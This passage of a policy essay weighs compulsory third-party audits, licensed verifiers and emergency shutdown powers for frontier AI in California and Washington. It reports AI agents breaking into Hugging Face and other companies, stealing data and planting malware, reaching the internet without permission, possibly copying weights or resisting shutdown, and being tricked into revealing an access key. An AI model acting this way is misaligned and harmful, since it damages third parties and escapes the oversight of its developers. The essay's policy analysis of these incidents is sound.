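|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
| Who sets the standards? | Government sets the goals and private regulators write the rules | Verifiers propose plans for the attorney general to approve | Verifiers propose methods, and the state sets criteria for approving verifiers | The state sets minimum standards and verifiers turn them into tests |
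| What does a company gain by passing? | Permission to operate | A presumption of reasonable care in court | Evidence it can use in court | Compliance with the law |

SB 813 allows a company to pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious form of bribery, but verifiers, like Gujarat's auditors, still have an incentive to please the companies that might hire them again. The state can drop a verifier for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, which would help outsiders spot conflicts of interest.

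Senator Jerry McNerney's office says his law establishes independent evaluations of AI, but also calls it a voluntary framework, which is more accurate. Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that set minimum standards for AI audits carried out under state laws. The registry would therefore matter much more if California required frontier developers to be audited.

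Newsom's panel, which included Hadfield, recommended this. Under the plan, as Wiblin describes it in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, licensed evaluators would get full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their unredacted findings. If a company could not prove that it was following the rules, a court could forbid it to develop models further until it did. Wiblin strongly supports the plan but accepts that the shortage of qualified evaluators would limit it.

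The idea is spreading beyond California. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft Great American AI Act under which large developers would hire federally licensed verifiers. Virginia has ordered officials to study whether such a system would work.

### Power to stop a model

Fines and audits cannot stop a model that is already causing harm. The EU AI Office can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and the US government used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. California has no comparable power, but the panel's 18 November report recommends one.

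UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model before issuing an emergency order. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

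Developers would also have to show in advance that they could shut their models down, and test how a shutdown might fail, for example if a model copied its weights to another computer or resisted. These tests could be more valuable than a shutdown order itself, because a company cannot obey the order if it is unable to stop its model.

Officials would also have to learn about the danger in time. OpenAI's agents finished breaking into Hugging Face on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected them to the attack, so a shutdown order on 20 July could not have prevented the break-in. The panel's reporting proposals would partly address this problem by requiring companies to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and by cutting the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Under those rules, California officials might have learned in May that an agent had reached the internet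 without permission, but only if OpenAI had recognised this as a loss of control.

The panel also wants the state to be able to limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems that do AI research. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents this as a way to control recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divided their computing power. Legislators would need to define AI research tightly enough that companies couldn't evade the limit by relabeling their work.

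None of these recommendations is law. In early December, Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* reported that four legislators had drafted bills based on them. The station did not have all their names, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom planned an executive order so that agencies could start preparing before the legislature voted. His successor, Xavier Becerra, supports standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the limit on AI research.

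A California law passed in the normal way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. They would need only a simple majority in a special session, but the law would then take effect about three months after the session ended. AI changed so much between the passage of SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in that the choice of procedure could matter almost as much as the wording of the bills.

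### Lawsuits under existing law

Governments can also act without new AI laws. The same week the panel's report came out, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against deceptive business practices, which could include false safety claims to customers.

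A lawsuit can reveal things that a voluntary investigation cannot. METR's team at OpenAI could not examine the warning signs in May or the decision to let the hacking test continue in June. A court can order a company to hand over relevant records and make its managers answer questions under oath, and the company can't end the inquiry when it becomes uncomfortable. If California wins, other developers might also expect to be held liable for what their agents do, which would give them a stronger reason to supervise those agents.

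However, California sued about four months after the break-in, and large cases often take years. Many end in settlements that keep much of the evidence confidential. Lawsuits work best when the harm is clear and the victim knows who caused it. In this case, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. But if the agents had escaped without damaging anyone else's systems, there might have been nothing to sue over, even though the same weakness could have caused a disaster next time.

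## The case against compulsory audits and public spending

David Sacks thinks the threat of lawsuits already gives AI companies good reason to be careful, and that compulsory audits would mostly protect the largest companies from competition. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. Some critics have narrower objections. The Frontier Model Forum, the big developers' industry body, accepts outside assessment as long as developers decide when they need it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes compulsory audits but would give the federal testing centre more money and authority. The investor Marc Andreessen distrusts the government and fears that officials would use safety as a reason to control the industry.

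Many people on both sides have money at stake. Sacks and Andreessen invest in start-ups that might have to pay for audits, and the Forum's members are the companies that auditors would check. On the other side, evaluators would gain guaranteed customers. CNBC (2026) reports that Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, helped draft a bill in Congress that would create them. These interests are a good reason to look for evidence beyond each side's claims, though they don't make anyone wrong.

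### Fixed costs and small companies

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits. Sacks replied that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

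His arithmetic is sound. A moderate-assurance audit costs about $1 million, which is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million in sales. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so the audit would cost it about 0.0015% of that. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that small firms struggle most with complicated rules, citing an article from Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

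There are several estimates of what AI rules cost, but none measures the cost of auditing a frontier developer. Thierer's *Comments of the R Street Institute* cites the European Commission's estimate for the EU AI Act, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects higher estimates. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) examines a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. In a later article for AEI, a conservative think tank, he estimates the cost of a California bill on automated decisions.

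| Rule | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $193,000 to $330,000 at first, then $71,400 a year | European Commission, 2021 | Made before the Act covered general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act | As much as €400,000, or 17% of development costs | Studies cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* | Upper limits that apply only to some systems |
| Proposed US reporting rule | 5,000 hours a year, shared by up to 15 companies | Commerce Department | Covers reports rather than audits |
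| California's AB 1018 | $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years | Four AI models, prompted by Rinehart | Not about frontier models |

Rinehart, who worries about the burden of regulation, calls official estimates of compliance burdens "notoriously unreliable". Three trade associations told the Commerce Department that its figure was much too low. When Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company, compared with 333 in the official estimate. The chatbots' answers are weak evidence, but official estimates are often poor too. A federal review found one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

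Even the high estimates of reporting costs are small for a frontier developer. One executive put the cost of the reporting rule at up to $815,500 a year. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, costs around $100 million. A year of reporting would add less than 1% to that.

Small companies are exempt from most of the laws and bills to which Sacks's objection would apply. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. When it was still a draft in 2025, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet its size conditions, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. The FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped to draft, would require licensed verifiers only for companies that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development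 over three years. According to Kahn, Amodei claims that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage.

The EU's data protection law shows what can happen without such exemptions. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors in the week after the law took effect in 2018. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of that year, except in advertising. Small firms had to obey the law too, so it is a better guide to rules like AB 1018 than to audits of a few giant developers.

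Exempting small companies could leave some dangerous models unaudited, a drawback that Sacks does not mention. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. But a threshold low enough to cover every dangerous model would also cover many harmless companies. For those companies, free public testing tools would make more sense than a compulsory $1 million audit.

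A shortage of auditors could hurt smaller developers even if they could afford the fee. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the pseudonymous critic Amuse on X credits the FRONTIER Act's sponsors with exempting small developers but worries that too few auditors would qualify. Large developers below the top tier would still need an annual audit, and the richest companies might book the best auditors first. Under the bill, Congress's watchdog would check every year whether there are enough auditors, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

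### Companies that ask for regulation

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win rules that would shut out its competitors. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this case in more detail. In a September essay, Amodei asked Congress for transparency and outside audits but did not mention product liability. Audits cost a big company little, but liability grows with the harm its products do. Townhall adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that two of its investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund groups that campaign on AI safety.

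It is reasonable to suspect that established companies ask for rules their rivals can't afford, as Stigler's theory of regulation predicts. But the companies that ask for a rule do not always benefit from it. According to Townhall, the most exposed competitor is Meta, whose open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Meta made over $60 billion in profit in 2025 and could easily pay for an audit. A ban on publishing weights or a long wait before each release would hurt it more, but lawmakers can require audits without imposing either.

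OpenAI's lobbying is better evidence of capture than Anthropic's motives are. OpenAI supports the part of the FRONTIER Act that creates private verifiers. Another congressman working on AI legislation, Josh Gottheimer, thinks outside audits are not enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. OpenAI may believe that private verifiers would do better work, but it also has an obvious reason to prefer an inspector it can choose and pay.

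The AI Now Institute, a research group and one of the tech industry's harshest critics, shares this worry. It warns that audits could entrench the industry's power and distract from more structural changes, and it notes that tech companies are taking a leading role in AI auditing. Sacks and AI Now agree that companies could turn audits to their advantage, but Sacks wants less regulation, while AI Now wants measures that go further. Their shared objection applies mainly to audits where the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee or helps to write the standard.

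Sacks also makes an accusation about cartels. In a post of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "stop pretending" they needed an antitrust exemption to slow down. He has a point about rivals agreeing on how fast to develop AI, because companies that agree to release fewer products can also charge more for them. But that concern doesn't apply to audits, which don't require Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on anything or even talk to each other.

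### Skill, speed and political control

Sacks calls federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he expects models to wait in line for testing and points out that federal regulators can take years to approve a new drug or aircraft. An AI model could be obsolete by then. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true, but few of them replace their main product every few months.

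The queue is a problem only if a company needs permission before it can release a model. Under Illinois's law, an auditor will report once a year while the company carries on working. An annual audit might come too late for a particular model, but it could still reveal that a company monitors its training badly, a fault that can last through several models.

Thierer's doubts about officials are narrower. He told the House subcommittee that state governments lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models, and he wants Congress to override state laws on these models. But he would have the federal testing centre oversee the models' safety. So although he criticises compulsory audits, he favours spending more public money on evaluation.

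Critics of the government have a good example from spring 2026, when the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a model and no set threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "improvised licensing regime".

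On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no details, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The administration was worried about a way round Fable's safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, says the method amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and that other models could easily find the same flaws. He strongly opposed the order, but if his facts are right, it shut down two models over something other models could also do.

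Sacks defended the administration the next day and said it was up to Anthropic to resolve the matter. His position is hard to reconcile with his warnings about officials who approve models, since this order was faster and more arbitrary than any of the audit laws. Officials intervened without an audit law, so rejecting audits does not prevent government intervention. A law that set out the grounds for an order, required officials to give reasons and allowed a quick appeal would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June.

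Andreessen fears officials' intentions rather than their incompetence. In remarks quoted in PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), he describes meetings in Washington during the Biden administration. He says officials told him that AI would belong to two or three big companies working closely with the government, and that investors should not fund AI start-ups. He was partly paraphrasing, and this is only his account. If the officials said this, start-ups had reason to fear any agency that could decide who may build a model.

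Sacks predicts that such an agency would also control what models say. On a podcast in November, he imagined a federal AI department that would review every frontier model and block its release until the developer addressed the department's concerns, including those about disinformation. He thinks this would lead to "a surveillance and censorship state". An official who can delay a product worth billions might be able to get changes with a hint instead of a formal order.

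This is a serious objection to giving officials broad power to approve models. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it considers unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in court. The risk of censorship would depend on how the bill defined "unsafe". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers mass casualties and damage above $1 billion, so an official could not use it against a chatbot for its politics. Audits under a definition like that would be hard to use for censorship, especially if the auditor could not stop a release.

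If the government licenses auditors, officials could refuse licences to evaluators whose views they dislike. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their ideology. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters tend to favour slower AI development. A later administration could exclude evaluators with the opposite views. Congress could make such exclusions harder by basing licences on published tests of skill and letting rejected applicants appeal.

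### Lives, growth and China

Thierer argues that compulsory certification would treat new technology as "guilty until proven innocent" and could hold back life-saving inventions. This harm is easy to overlook because incident reports do not include people who die for lack of a treatment that nobody has developed yet.

In an invented example, a new model would help doctors save 10,000 more lives a year than their current one, so delaying its release by 30 days would mean about 820 more deaths. An audit during those 30 days would save 1,000 lives on average if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed a million people by 0.1 percentage points, which would justify the delay. With a reduction of only 0.05 points, it would save 500 and do more harm than good. Supporters of audits therefore can't assume that delay is always safer. But all the harm in this example comes from the delay, so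 an audit that ran alongside the company's own tests could be worthwhile even with the smaller reduction.

Thierer also says heavy regulation devastated Europe's digital economy. Europe does have few large technology companies, but it also has less venture capital than the United States and a market split among many languages and legal systems. He does not separate the effect of regulation from these other causes, so his claim is weak evidence about audits.

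Opponents of compulsory audits argue that every week an American company spends on an audit gives its Chinese competitors a week to catch up. Sacks says that China will win if the United States requires approval before release. Yet in September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He added that China was unlikely to join a global agreement and that this had to be taken into account. Still, he evidently finds some delay acceptable if the two companies choose it themselves.

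Whether a check threatens the American lead depends mostly on how long it takes. Amodei's plan included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to develop the next one, and these delays could add up over several generations. A test that takes 20 working days while other work continues would slow development much less. Some audits could protect the lead by finding weak security before a Chinese spy used it to steal the weights of an American model. Such a theft would help China far more than a month's delay would.

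### Leaks and accidents

Any check, compulsory or voluntary, that depends on secret information creates another way for that information to leak. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show how this can happen, although METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using a program that AI had written. A flaw in the program silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days (METR, 2026). An attacker asked an agent for its access key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits for public models over the next three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because it often runs very large tests and partly because an AI company had given it the credits for free, so it received no bill.

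In the second incident, in May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models tried to get into METR's systems and trick its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to contain only harmless data but also held some outputs from sensitive models. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

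METR deserves credit for publishing all this, but it is a small nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and is unlikely to match the security of a company with thousands of employees. The risk also grows with the number of evaluators. If each had a 2% chance per year of a serious leak, a company that gave five of them deep access would face about a 10% chance each year that at least one leaked.

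The safest way to limit leaks is to have a few evaluators work on the company's own computers and take away only their conclusions. METR's embedded team at Anthropic already works much like this. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong argument against sending model weights to every licensed auditor, but a weaker one against letting a small team read the logs on site.

Outside testers can also be involved in the kind of accident they are supposed to prevent. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Gemini's break-ins at three companies happened during a test run by the security firm Irregular, which was also involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. The developers asked for this testing, so these accidents are not an argument against compulsion itself. But a law that greatly increased the number of hacking tests would need rules for how testers contain the models.

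### Checks on the companies' own terms

The case for self-policing is that developers know their models best and can change their tests in a day, while a legislature might take years. President Trump said "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" after AI executives signed his voluntary accord in September, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP that self-policing puts a lot of faith in the companies' intentions, and that the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve.

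The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can repeat a developer's tests, try different ones or supply missing expertise. For example, they might check whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes. But the Forum says that such assessments cannot replace internal safety work, and that developers should choose their timing and depth. It also notes that few organisations can do them well, that the assessments lack shared technical standards, and that some tests would reveal trade secrets.

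Thierer raises a similar problem of measurement. He writes that auditing an algorithm is nothing like auditing a ledger, where the numbers either add up or don't. *AI Regulation*, an academic essay on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, warns that proposed rules often don't fit the harm they are meant to prevent. A law that required auditors to certify that a model was "safe" would deserve this criticism. But whether OpenAI monitored all of its training runs is a factual question, and checking it would be much closer to auditing a ledger.

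The Forum also gives a good reason to want more outside checks. It reports that when assessors repeat a company's tests, they often find subtle problems, such as mistakes in how the company ran the test or results that change with small differences in wording. If these problems are common among companies that invite assessors, they are probably at least as common among companies that don't.

The Forum sensibly recommends testing a model more deeply as it approaches a dangerous threshold, but the company measures how close the model is. If the company's tests underestimate the model, it will also conclude that the model needs less outside testing, so the arrangement is likely to fail where an outside check would be most useful. A law could fix this by requiring a basic check of every frontier model and making deeper tests depend on the results.

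A better internal system might catch some of these errors without giving outsiders access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing a practice that banks and listed companies have used for decades. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board rather than to the managers whose work they check. They are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information, and they can keep monitoring a problem after an outside evaluator has left.

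Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels. The ratings in this table are their own judgements, and the questions are examples of what an auditor could have asked at OpenAI in 2026.

| Level | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do Astra's safeguards withstand new kinds of attack? | Fast | High |
| System | Does monitoring cover every run in which a model can use tools? | Moderately fast | Medium |
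| Governance | Do warnings from staff reach the leaders who can stop a test? | Slowly | Low |

Existing outside evaluations mostly cover the first level, but the Hugging Face break-in also involved failures of monitoring and leadership. An internal auditor could have investigated both from May without exposing any secrets.

The drawback of internal audit is its lack of independence. An internal auditor's salary and career depend on the company, and a board may be reluctant to confront a powerful founder. The public does not normally see the reports either. Gomez and colleagues suggest a mixed team, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and limits what each can see. They describe internal audit as a complement to outside evaluation, which is probably how it works best. It could make outside audits cheaper, because an outsider could check a sample of the internal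 auditor's work instead of starting from nothing.

### Lawsuits, insurance and competition

In his September post, Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would face enormous liability if their products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack. He added that the market already punishes models that act unpredictably, so making them more reliable after the Hugging Face break-in was simply good business. Thierer similarly wants officials to use existing courts and agencies before creating new rules. A trade group's policy analyst, quoted in Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, complained that SB 53 punishes missing paperwork rather than real harm.

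Liability has one clear advantage over audits, which is that a company that can be sued has to worry about everything that could go wrong, including dangers no auditor thought to look for. Some supporters of regulation also want more liability. Alex Pascal, who heads a research centre on the internet and society, told AP that the country needs strong legal liability as well as regulation.

However, customers and courts can punish only the failures they know about. In July 2026, after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and discovered that its models had broken into three companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody detected these break-ins when they happened, although the models stole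 data in one case and planted malicious software in another. Lawsuits and lost customers therefore could not have made Anthropic more careful in the meantime.

Freedman and Hadfield, who campaign for licensed verifiers, add that insurers have no trusted, independent basis for judging the risk of an AI catastrophe. If they are right, audits would support insurance rather than compete with it. An insurer could charge a company more for poor monitoring, but it would first have to learn about the monitoring from someone other than the company.

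Sacks also rightly objects to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Under the early draft of SB 813, a certificate from a lenient verifier could have made it harder for victims to win lawsuits. An audit that leaves victims free to sue avoids this problem, and its findings could help them prove their case.

### Who gains from public money

Townhall says federal AI regulation would likely create "a regulatory moat built and staffed by taxpayers", meaning the public would pay for a system that keeps Anthropic's competitors out. Public money could also replace private money that would have come anyway. METR received $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, raised another $40 million, and that Andrew Freedman of Fathom expects much more capital to arrive.

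This private investment weakens the case for giving public money to evaluators in general. But Vals AI tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, and customers will pay for those results. Public money is less likely to displace private investment if it funds basic methods, which have few paying customers.

Anthropic has said that funding for independent evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If taxpayers paid for routine checks on a company of its size, Sacks's allies would be right to call that a subsidy. This is another reason to prefer a levy.

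Governments have a mixed record of funding technology. The US Defense Department funded ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. The Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011, but it also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the money early. Supporting particular companies, as the Energy Department did, gives politicians a chance to favour their friends, whereas many organisations could use ARPANET's results.

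Favouritism is a real danger in AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal that month, that Trump then lobbied the company's board directly, and that Huang was back in his job 11 days after resigning. No public money was involved, but a president who intervenes for one company's chief executive might also steer grants or evaluation contracts. Congress could limit this risk by having independent reviewers award the money and requiring recipients to publish their methods, so that a favoured company's competitors could use them too.
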